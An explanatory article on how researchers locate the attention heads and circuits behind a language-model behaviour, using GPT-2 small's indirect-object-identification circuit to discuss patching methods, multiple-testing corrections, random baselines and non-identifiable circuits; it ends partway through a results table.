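# Partial and exhaustive searches for the model components behind a behaviour

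## Attributing a behaviour to parts of a model, and what widening the search means

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. In much of the work on language models, researchers choose a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and then identify the parts of the model that produce it. Testing everything takes a lot of computation, so they usually test only some parts, one at a time, on prompts from a few templates and with one kind of intervention. Finding out whether a wider search would identify the same parts requires further experiments.

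### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms the information at each position separately. The units inside an MLP block are called neurons. Heads and MLP blocks read from the residual stream and add their outputs back to it, and the model computes the logits from the stream's final state.

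GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, or 144 heads in all. It is tiny by today's standards, and a researcher can easily test every head. Head 6 of layer 9 is usually written 9.6, with both numbers counted from zero. A "component" is any part of a model to which one can assign an effect, such as an attention head, a neuron, an MLP block, a layer, or a connection between two of these.

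### The running example: indirect object identification

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named this task indirect object identification (IOI), because the model has to name the person who receives the drink. They measured success by the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's, here Mary minus John. Over 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

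Many parts of the model raise the scores of both names, for instance by detecting that a name should come next. The subtraction cancels these contributions and leaves what affects the choice between Mary and John.

### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest way to test whether a head matters is to remove its contribution. In an ablation, a researcher runs the model on a prompt and records the logit difference, then runs it again with the head's output replaced by an uninformative value, called the ablation baseline, and compares the two results. Wang and colleagues found that a baseline of zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. They instead used the head's mean output over sentences with the same template and three unrelated names, where no name repeats and no single answer is right. Other researchers have used other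 baselines, and the choice can change which heads appear to matter.

Activation patching replaces a head's output with the output the same head produces on a different prompt. The procedure for one head runs as follows:

1. Write a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which differs from it in the detail of interest.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the head's activation, meaning its output on that prompt.
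3. Run the model on the clean prompt, overwrite the head's activation with the saved one, and let all later layers recompute.
4. Calculate the patching score, S = (metric in the patched run) − (metric in the clean run).

A sweep repeats this for each head in turn. When the metric is the logit difference, a negative S means the head pushed the model towards the right name, and a positive S means it pushed the model away from it. Patching every component takes too long in large models, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the scores from gradients.

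The head's activation can also be copied in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the corrupted run. The corrupted run is then the natural baseline, so the score is the patched run's metric minus the corrupted run's. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Corrupting one activation in an otherwise clean run tests whether the behaviour needs that activation, while restoring one in an otherwise corrupted run tests whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back.

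If a behaviour needs two heads, A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, and restoring only one after both are corrupted does not bring it back. If either head is enough, corrupting A alone has no effect because B still works, but restoring A alone after both are corrupted brings the behaviour back. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore miss components in one of these two cases.

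### The original circuit

Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, which lets a patched head influence only chosen later components. They looked for the heads that affect the logits directly, then for the heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the input. They found a circuit, a subset of components said to carry out the behaviour, made up of 26 heads in seven classes.

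| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the repetition by another route, which relies on the previous token heads |
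| S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last position and steer the name mover heads away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the last position to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name to which they attend |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little at first, and more once the name mover heads are gone |

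Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that appears twice. When a token appears for the second time, the head attends to the token that followed it the first time and raises that token's logit, so A B … A leads to B. The copying task is to predict the second copy of the sequence. Induction heads also occur well beyond this task.

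Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by widening their own search. Most classes of heads had several members, which suggested redundancy, so they ablated all three name mover heads at once to check for copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then ran another round of path patching with the name movers still ablated and found the heads that had compensated for the loss. When other components offset the loss of an ablated one, which researchers call self-repair, the ablated component's measured effect is too small.

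To check the whole circuit, they ablated every head outside it. The logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model when everything else is ablated. The IOI circuit has since become a standard test case for methods that locate behaviours, and later researchers have run many further tests on it.

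### Four ways to widen a search

A search can be widened to cover more components, combinations of components, more prompts, or other interventions and metrics. A partial sweep tests only some components of a given kind, or only a shortlist chosen with a score that takes less compute. An exhaustive map gives a measured effect for every component of a stated kind, under one stated intervention, metric and set of prompts. It can therefore cover every component of that kind and still leave out combinations, other prompts, and other interventions and metrics.

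Wang and colleagues tested every head but mostly did not study the MLP blocks. In a side experiment they ablated the blocks one at a time, and only the first made much difference. When they ablated all the others together, the logit difference dropped to −1.1, meaning the model now favoured the wrong name. The task therefore depends on more than the 26 heads they listed.

That side experiment also shows why combinations matter. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and nobody can test all the larger subsets. Adding up single-head effects is a poor substitute when heads can compensate for one another. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ablating the three name mover heads together lowered the margin between the names by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating them along with their backups lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 obtained by adding up the eleven separate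 effects. For a random set of heads of the same size, the sum was close to the joint effect. Testing heads one at a time can also miss heads that matter in combination. Among ten heads that *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested in every combination, heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 had little effect alone but contributed in pairs.

The method of choosing combinations also matters. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model to test whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were a random subset or a whole class. But a greedy search, which added heads one by one to widen the gap, found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

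Researchers can widen the search over prompts by varying the sentences that elicit the behaviour or the corrupted sentences paired with them. Patching detects only components whose activity differs between the two. If the corrupted sentence swaps Mary and John throughout, it still repeats a name in the same place, so a head that detects repetition behaves much the same in both runs. If it has three fresh names, no name repeats, and patching detects that head. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports this difference from patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Induction head 5.5 had the second-largest effect in the model when the corrupted sentences had three fresh names, but all four induction heads fell out of the top 26 when the names were swapped.

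The choice of clean prompts also matters. Wang and colleagues used their knowledge of the circuit to write passages in which both names repeat. They inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as one saying she had a good day, between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model preferred the wrong name on 23% of these passages, compared with less than 1% of the original sentences. The heads that explain the model's behaviour on the original templates may not explain its behaviour on these passages.

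The remaining axis covers the intervention and the metric. Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched every head in both directions on the same 1,000 prompt pairs, with three new names in the corrupted sentences. The table shows the results for five heads. In both columns, a positive number means the head helps, and the rank is its place among all 144 heads.

| Head | Class | Gain when restored (rank) | Loss when corrupted (rank) |
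|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.58 (1) | +0.29 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | +1.21 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.02 (19) | +1.08 (2) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) |

Each column covers every head individually, but the top-ranked head differs between columns. Restoring head 8.6 gains nothing, which is unsurprising because the head steers the name movers away from John, and a corrupted sentence with fresh names contains no "Mary" for them to copy. In a clean run, however, the same head matters more than any other.

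The gap between the columns has an exact form. Four runs are involved: clean, corrupted, clean with the head corrupted, and corrupted with the head restored. If Y stands for the metric in each, then

loss when corrupted − gain when restored = Y(clean) − Y(head corrupted) − Y(head restored) + Y(corrupted).

Vaidvanathan and colleagues call this quantity the interaction. It measures how much the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. For head 9.9 it is −2.28, because the head contributes far less when the rest of the model is already working. They prove that the interaction is zero if the head's contribution and the information that bypasses it through the residual stream add up in the later layers. Otherwise its size is at most the product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the head's output, how far it moves the bypassing information, and the curvature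 of the later computation. The interaction therefore stays small when the prompts are similar. The rank correlation between the two maps was 0.92 with swapped names and 0.51 with three new ones, so the choice of corrupted sentence also determines how much the direction of patching matters.

Metrics can disagree in much the same way. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is cruder still, since it changes only when a component changes the model's answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics and trusting the logit difference most where they disagree.

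*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reproduced part of the original list. Its sweep, which restored each head at the last position on 30 prompt pairs, again ranked heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 highest and found that 10.7 worked against the answer. This agrees with the "restored" column above but is not evidence about the "corrupted" column.

Extending the search to another model falls outside all four axes, because a claim about GPT-2 small can be true whatever other models do. Results so far are mixed on whether findings carry over between models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found that every part of the circuit also operates in the larger GPT-2 medium, where 25 of the 32 most important heads also served a different task, naming the colour of an object. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*,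 tested three models of about a billion active parameters and found that the main cause was a different class of head in each.

### What counts as a reversal

A reversal occurs when a wider search contradicts the earlier conclusion. It can do so on five points, each of which has an invented example here:

- Identity (which components matter): a shortlist of 20 heads puts head 4.2 first, but a sweep of all heads traces most of the behaviour to head 7.1, which was not on the list.
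- Location (where they lie): on short prompts the effect sits in layers 5 to 8, and on long prompts in layers 15 to 18.
- Sign (whether they help or hurt): ablating head 6.3 alone lowers the score of the right answer, but once head 8.4 is gone too, ablating 6.3 raises it.
- Existence (whether there is an effect at all): ablating a head costs ten points of accuracy on 40 prompts and nothing measurable on 4,000.
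- Specificity (whether the effect belongs to these components and this behaviour): ablating five "date heads" ruins the model's answers about dates, but so does ablating five random heads from the same layers.

The random heads in the last example are a matched control, which means they are equal in number to the heads being tested, come from the same layers, and undergo the same intervention. Without a matched control, a large effect may show only that the model is sensitive to damage in those layers.

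A finding is weakened when the effect only shrinks. For example, if ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 2.0 on the first set of prompts and by 0.8 on the next, we can still conclude that the head helps. Self-repair often shrinks effects in this way. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backup components compensate for about 70% of a loss, which leaves an effect that is usually still visible.

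The label depends on the earlier conclusion. Head 9.9's effect drops from 2.58 when researchers restore it to 0.29 when they corrupt it. This is a weakening of the claim that the head helps the model choose Mary, but a reversal of identity for the claim that it matters more than any other head, because eleven heads rank above it in the corruption test. Head 9.6's effect changes sign between the two tests, so the claim that it helps holds only when researchers restore it.

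## What statistics predicts when many components are tested

Some reversals are due to chance rather than to anything inside the model. A head's measured effect is an average over a sample of prompts, and a different sample would give a different average. The standard error is the typical distance between such an average and the true effect. In the usual test, a researcher calls an effect significant at the 5% level if it lies more than about two standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time for a head with no effect. That risk is tolerable for one head chosen in advance, but researchers who test many heads and report the ones that pass are more likely to report at least one that has no effect.

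### False positives and inflated winners

If no head has any effect and the tests are independent, each test gives the right answer with probability 0.95, so the chance of at least one false positive in m tests is 1 − 0.95^m. This is 46% for the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small and above 99.9% for all 144 heads, which give 144 × 0.05 = 7.2 false positives on average. The average is the same if the tests are not independent, but the false positives then tend to cluster, so many samples of prompts produce hardly any and a few produce dozens.

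The largest estimated effect also grows with the number of heads tested. Among 12 heads with no effect, it is on average about 1.6 standard errors above zero, and among 144 it is about 2.6. If the standard error is 0.1, the best of 144 such heads appears on average to add about 0.26 to the logit difference. The top estimate is also inflated when heads do matter, because the head that ranks first usually does so partly because of its true effect and partly because of luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The remedy is to choose a head on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another.

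Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, measured this inflation in Mistral-7B, which has 1,024 heads. The prompts described survey respondents by two attributes, such as age group and political party. Robbani scored each head by how well the distances between its outputs for different groups correlated with the distances between those groups' real answers in Pew surveys. For age and party, the best head had a correlation of 0.74, but this fell to between 0.59 and 0.63 when Robbani chose the head on part of the data and scored it on the rest. For race and religion, the correlation fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32. These scores measure what a head represents, not its effect on the output, but selection inflates both kinds of score in the same way.

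Robbani also shuffled the group labels in the survey data, so that a head could match them only by luck. In one in 20 shuffles, the best head still reached a correlation of at least 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the attributes. With the real labels, the best head's correlation was higher than this for all six combinations of attributes, so the finding that some heads mirror the survey held, although the best heads' scores were too high.

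### Missed components

Testing fewer heads reduces these errors but increases the risk of missing an important head. A random sample of 24 of the 144 heads includes the strongest head only one time in six. It includes at least one of the three name mover heads 42% of the time, and all three only once in 241 draws. A shortlist based on a score that takes little compute should do better than a random sample, but only to the extent that the score correlates with the real effect.

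Suppose one head has a true effect of four standard errors and the other 143 have none. The table compares testing 24 randomly chosen heads with testing all 144, using the same number of prompts per head. "Corrected" results use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests.

| Search | Chance of finding the head | False positives on average |
|---|---|---|
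| 24 random heads, uncorrected | 16% | 1.2 |
| 24 random heads, corrected | 14% | 0.05 |
| All 144 heads, uncorrected | 98% | 7.2 |
| All 144 heads, corrected | 66% | 0.05 |

Without a correction, the full sweep of 144 heads finds the head six times as often as the draw of 24 and produces six times as many false positives. The correction removes nearly all the false positives and about a third of the detections, but the corrected sweep still finds the head almost five times as often as the corrected draw. Using more prompts can recover the lost detections. To detect a given effect 80% of the time, the corrected sweep needs about 2.5 times as many prompts per head as a single test.

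### Correcting for the number of tests

The usual corrections start from p-values. A head's p-value is the probability that a head with no effect would give a result at least as extreme. Under the Bonferroni correction, a head in a sweep of 144 counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, however the tests depend on one another. The correction is stricter than necessary when heads behave alike. If all 144 heads were copies of one head, they would amount to a single test, but the threshold would still be divided by 144.

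The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced in 1995, controls the false discovery rate instead. This is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. At a rate of 5%, a researcher accepts roughly one false lead in every 20 in exchange for finding more of the real effects. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
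2. Compare the k-th p-value with k × 0.05/m.
3. Find the largest k that meets its threshold, and declare that result and all those above it in the list significant.

Here is an example with five heads:

| k | p-value | Threshold | Meets its own threshold | Declared significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
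| 4 | 0.035 | 0.04 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.05 | No | No |

The largest k that meets its threshold is 4, so four heads pass, including one that missed its own threshold. Bonferroni would require a p-value of 0.01 or less from every head and would keep only the first. Many researchers report adjusted p-values instead. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, gives the formula q(i) = the smallest value of m × p(j)/j over all j ≥ i. In the example, the second head's adjusted value comes from j = 4 and is 0.035 × 5/4, or 0.044, which is below 0.05.

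The max-statistic permutation test takes its threshold from the data. One version relies on the fact that if no head has an effect, positive and negative results are equally likely on each prompt:

1. Calculate a test statistic for every head, such as its mean effect divided by its standard error.
2. For each prompt, toss a coin and on heads reverse the sign of every component's effect on that prompt.
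3. Recalculate all the statistics and record only the largest.
4. Repeat this many times. A component passes if its original statistic exceeds the recorded maximum in at least 95% of the repeats.

Each coin toss applies to all components at once, so the shuffled data keep the correlations between them. The threshold drops to that of a single test if 144 attention heads are copies of one another, and is close to Bonferroni's if they are independent.

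Results for different heads and layers are usually correlated, because researchers measure them on the same prompts and neighbouring layers receive nearly the same residual stream. The max-statistic test therefore suits a claim that a particular head or layer matters, provided the prompts are independent. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a list of candidates for further testing. Its guarantee covers independent tests and, as Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved in 2001, certain forms of positive dependence. Heads that offset one another may not meet that condition. Benjamini and Yekutieli's version for arbitrary dependence divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This sum is about 5.6 for 144 heads, so the method loses much of its advantage over Bonferroni.

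### A sweep of 32 layers

Robbani used the max-statistic test in a sweep of every layer in Mistral-7B. Each prompt described a respondent from one group and included a survey question. Robbani took the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer at a token stating the respondent's identity and replaced them with those from a prompt about another group. Robbani then measured how far the model's predicted answers moved towards the other group's real answers. The sweep covered six combinations of attributes, each with 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per pair.

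If the 240 results for a combination are treated as independent, the winning layer remains significant after the correction in four of the six combinations. But the 20 questions for a pair involve the same two groups, so their errors are related. When Robbani used the 12 pairs as the units instead, no layer remained significant in any combination. The lowest p-value was 0.066, for layer 11 on race and political ideology. The winning layer also changed in four of the six combinations.

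One result did survive, for race and ideology at layer 11. Robbani had singled out this layer before the sweep because one of its heads matched the survey data well for all six combinations. In a test of that layer alone, the p-value was 0.0020, below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0042 for the 12 tests that Robbani ran at fixed layers. None of the other 11 tests passed. The same measured effect failed in the sweep, which tested all 32 layers. Multiplying 0.0020 by 32 gives 0.064, which is above 0.05, so the effect would have failed a Bonferroni correction as well as the max-statistic test. The failure of the other layers is weak evidence that they do nothing, since 12 pairs are too few to reliably identify the strongest of 32 layers.

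### Models with nothing to find

All these corrections apply to tests of whether an effect differs from zero. Hardly any head in a trained model has an effect of exactly zero, so with enough prompts almost every head becomes significant. A more informative comparison is with a model, a circuit or an intervention that lacks the supposed mechanism.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In the standard analysis of the time, which did not correct for multiple tests, some brain regions seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model from Google, with random weights instead of trained ones. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in the random network's activations correlated significantly,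 at the 5% level, with whether the review was positive. Correcting for multiple tests would probably remove these correlations.

Corrections do not help with the paper's next experiment, which used probes. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. On 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing. Yet none of the layers did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with fresh random weights. The p-value in this test is

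p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks),

so with 100 networks it cannot fall below 0.0099. In a test on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. Much of the information is already present in the vectors that represent the input tokens, and it survives a pass through random layers. A probe's success therefore does not show that the layer computed the property, let alone that the model uses it.

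Comparison with partly random networks gave stronger support to another published finding, that probes can predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open model. The comparison networks kept the trained input vectors but had random layers above them. Probes on the trained model's last layers still did better by about 25 standard deviations, so those layers do add geographical structure. The results are worse for sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many candidate features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) reports apparently interpretable features even in transformers with random weights.

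Pruning can also find a circuit for a task the model had no reason to learn. A pruning algorithm removes parts of a model until only those needed for a task remain. In 2025, Gao and colleagues pruned small transformers in which most weights were zero and obtained compact, readable circuits. A researcher who replicated their method then applied it to a nonsense task. In the original task, the model had to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. In the nonsense version, the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 units that followed this rule more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 units needed for the real task.

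This can happen because there are about 10^57 ways to choose 30 units out of 1,000, and an algorithm that keeps whatever gives the right output can find combinations that have little to do with how the intact model works. The same researcher pruned a model 100 times on a simplified version of the IOI task, using only sentences with one male and one female name. Of the 77 runs that reached the required accuracy, many produced circuits that failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences, so it must have been using something that these circuits left out.

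One safeguard is to compare a circuit with random circuits. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed such tests and applied them to six circuits. One test checks whether a circuit reproduces the full model better than a chosen share of random circuits. Another checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one.

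Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) made comparisons of this kind for individual heads in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*. At each position, a head computes a value vector from the residual stream there and outputs a weighted sum of the value vectors at that position and earlier ones. The output often points in a similar direction to the position's own value vector, and other researchers had proposed removing the part they share. Basavaraj and Kumar replaced the position's own value vector in the comparison with one from a random earlier position in the same text. Over 5,408 heads in nine models, the random vector accounted for 48% to 63% of the alignment, so about half of the alignment is background that any earlier position would show, and the rest is specific to the position's own value vector.

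They also tested whether the effects of editing single heads can be measured reliably. They removed the shared part from one head at a time and recorded the change in the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, on two separate sets of 64 documents. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.80 for GPT-2, 0.53 for Pythia-410M and 0.42 for Pythia-160M. With a correlation of 0.42, a head three standard deviations above average on one set should be only about 1.3 above on the other. Measurements from a single set would therefore greatly exaggerate the effects of the top-ranked heads.

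Basavaraj and Kumar trained 24 small models from scratch, in eight matched groups of three. Each group had a standard model, one that could learn to remove the part of each head's output along its own value vector, and one that could learn to remove the part along a fixed random direction. The random-direction option made no detectable difference to the loss (+0.0011, p = 0.197). The own-value option lowered the loss by 0.0029 (p = 0.0023). It also beat the random-direction option in a direct comparison (p = 0.0018), so the benefit, though tiny, is specific to the own-value direction.

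### When several circuits fit equally well

Extra prompts reduce sampling error, but they cannot separate two explanations that predict exactly the same results. Statisticians call a question non-identifiable if even unlimited data of the available kind would leave more than one answer possible.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A model has an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal units, A and B, that each copy it. The output is 1 if either unit is 1, so it always equals X. The output stays correct when either unit alone is set to 0. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are therefore all perfectly faithful, however many inputs a researcher tries. Preferring small circuits does not help the researcher choose between {A} and {B}, because they are the same size.

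A different kind of intervention distinguishes the candidates. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 rules out {B}, because the model outputs 1 but {B} predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, so only {A, B} remains. Adding kinds of intervention can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. But in a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

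Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations in networks small enough for a computer to list the candidates. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each possible circuit on its own, and 85 were right every time. They found an average of 536 consistent ways per circuit to interpret its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

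As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on more tasks at once lowered the number, at least up to four tasks. Several explanations also fitted untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate.

Toy networks may make the problem look worse than it is. The 85 circuits all come from the same six hidden neurons, so they overlap heavily and some may be trivial variants of others. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) addressed this by looking for circuits in GPT-2 that overlap as little as possible. They searched the model's roughly 32,500 connections between components for a small set that solves the IOI task when all other connections carry zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the same connections.

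The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each favoured the right name in every sentence. They shared 96 connections, which gives a Jaccard index (the number of shared items divided by the number in at least one set) of 0.041. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. The rest of the model performed at about chance when either circuit was removed, so each circuit looked necessary as well as sufficient.

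In 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Circuits made up only of shared connections still kept more than 90% accuracy when they had shrunk to 11. Chen and colleagues then found three connections that reached 86.7% accuracy by themselves: from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally works against the right answer. In the three-connection circuit, the head receives nothing that could direct its attention, so it may simply attend to all words equally and lower the score of "John" more because "John" occurs twice. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a route that the intact model does not use.

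Chen and colleagues conclude that no component is indispensable, but their evidence is mixed. When they deleted the three connections from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. A new search that could not use the three connections found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full set of sentences, and succeeded only when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. A stricter criterion narrowed the range of circuits but did not reduce it to one. With another search method, the least similar circuits from repeated runs had a Jaccard index of 0.06 if they only had to favour the right name, and 0.34 if they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests a less drastic interpretation, that circuits with different structures can carry out the same computation.

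Some claims about components are unaffected by non-identifiability. The effect of ablating head 9.9, with a stated baseline, metric and population of prompts, has one true value, which researchers can estimate more accurately with more data. An exhaustive map of such effects is therefore well defined. The claim that a particular set of heads is the mechanism may not have a single answer, because two searches can return different sets that are both sufficient for the task. The later result overturns the earlier one only if the earlier researchers claimed that their set was the only one.

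## Sweeps over every head compared with shortlists

A full sweep of single-head effects shows which important heads a shortlist has left out, but it can take a great deal of computation.

### The cost of an exhaustive map

An activation patching sweep over N components and P prompt pairs takes N × P patched runs, plus 2P ordinary runs on the clean and corrupted prompts. Sweeping the 144 heads of GPT-2 small with 1,000 pairs takes 146,000 runs of a tiny model. Llama-3.1-70B has more than 500 times as many parameters, and sweeping its 5,120 heads with only 200 pairs takes about a million runs. Layers before the patched one give the same results as in the unpatched run, so reusing those results saves about half the work.

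A sweep over smaller components takes far more runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted each neuron at each token position in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B as a separate component. A single prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion of them, and each needs its own run.

Researchers draw up shortlists in several ways. Some keep the heads whose attention fits an expected role, such as heads that attend from the last word to the correct name. Others search only the few layers where they expect the behaviour to arise, based on earlier work or a guess about the model. Still others estimate every component's effect from gradients and patch only the components with the largest estimates.

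### Attribution patching and its misses

Attribution patching, the standard gradient method, treats the model as if its output changed in a straight line as an activation changes. The estimated patching score is

Ŝ = (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂M/∂a,

where a is the component's activation, M is the metric, and the gradient ∂M/∂a is taken in the clean run. The activation is a vector, so the dot multiplies the change in each coordinate by its gradient and adds up the products. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every component at once. A backward pass costs about as much as two forward passes, so for 200 prompt pairs in Llama-3.1-70B the whole estimate costs about as much as 800 runs instead of a million.

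Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which this estimate misses components that matter. One is when attention is saturated, meaning that nearly all of a head's attention already goes to one token. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, then converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1. Suppose there are only two tokens to attend to, and the clean score for "Mary" is 6 units higher than the other, which gives "Mary" a weight of 0.998. If patching the query makes the score for "Mary" 2 units lower than the other, its weight falls by 0.88, to 0.12. But the gradient at the clean value is only 0.0025 per unit, so the straight-line estimate for this 8-unit change is a fall of 0.02.

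The other situation arises when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the true total is 0.05. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 5% gives −0.9975 and an estimated total of 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues proposed a remedy for each problem. For queries and keys, they recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the straight-line approximation only for the steps after that, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. To reduce cancellations, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. In Pythia-12B, the correction for queries and keys removed most of the misses among attention components on the prompts they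 plotted.

They also recommend patching the components with the largest estimates to confirm their effects. This catches false alarms but cannot find components whose estimates are wrongly close to zero. To account for those, they patch random subsets of the remaining components together, which gives a statistical bound on the size of any missed effect.

For the strongest heads, attribution patching can agree closely with a full sweep. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods for single heads in Llama-3.1-70B. The model had to continue abstract patterns, such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the next word is "risk". The two methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads, 90% of the top 50 and 91% of the top 150. Two random sets of 150 heads would share about four. The estimated and measured effects correlated at 0.983.

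The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60, because most heads have small effects and the two methods ordered those heads differently. The ordinary correlation depends mainly on the few heads with large effects. A shortlist from attribution patching would therefore have included nearly all the important heads in this model, but a low estimate would have been weak evidence that a head does nothing. The comparison covered only the heads' outputs, whereas Kramár and colleagues found most of the large misses among queries and keys.

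### Heads chosen by attention pattern

Attention patterns are a less reliable guide. Xu tested them on four tasks:

- IOI, with prompts like those about Mary and John.
- Greater-than: "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should continue with a number above 32.
- Successor: after five items in order, such as Monday to Friday, the model should give the next one.
- Variable binding: "Anna lives in Paris. Mark lives in Rome. Anna lives in" should continue with "Paris".

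The models were Pythia 1B and two from the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model: each token passes through only 8 of the 64 MLP blocks in each layer and uses about one billion of the model's seven billion parameters.

For each task, Xu measured how strongly every head attends from the last position to the token that should matter. Xu then replaced the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads with their means, and did the same for five random heads in the same layers as a comparison. The table shows the resulting changes in accuracy in percentage points, with those for random heads in brackets. The random-head results are averages of ten draws, except for variable binding, which had only one comparison.

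| Task | The chosen heads attend to | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | The right name | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| IOI | The repeated name | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |
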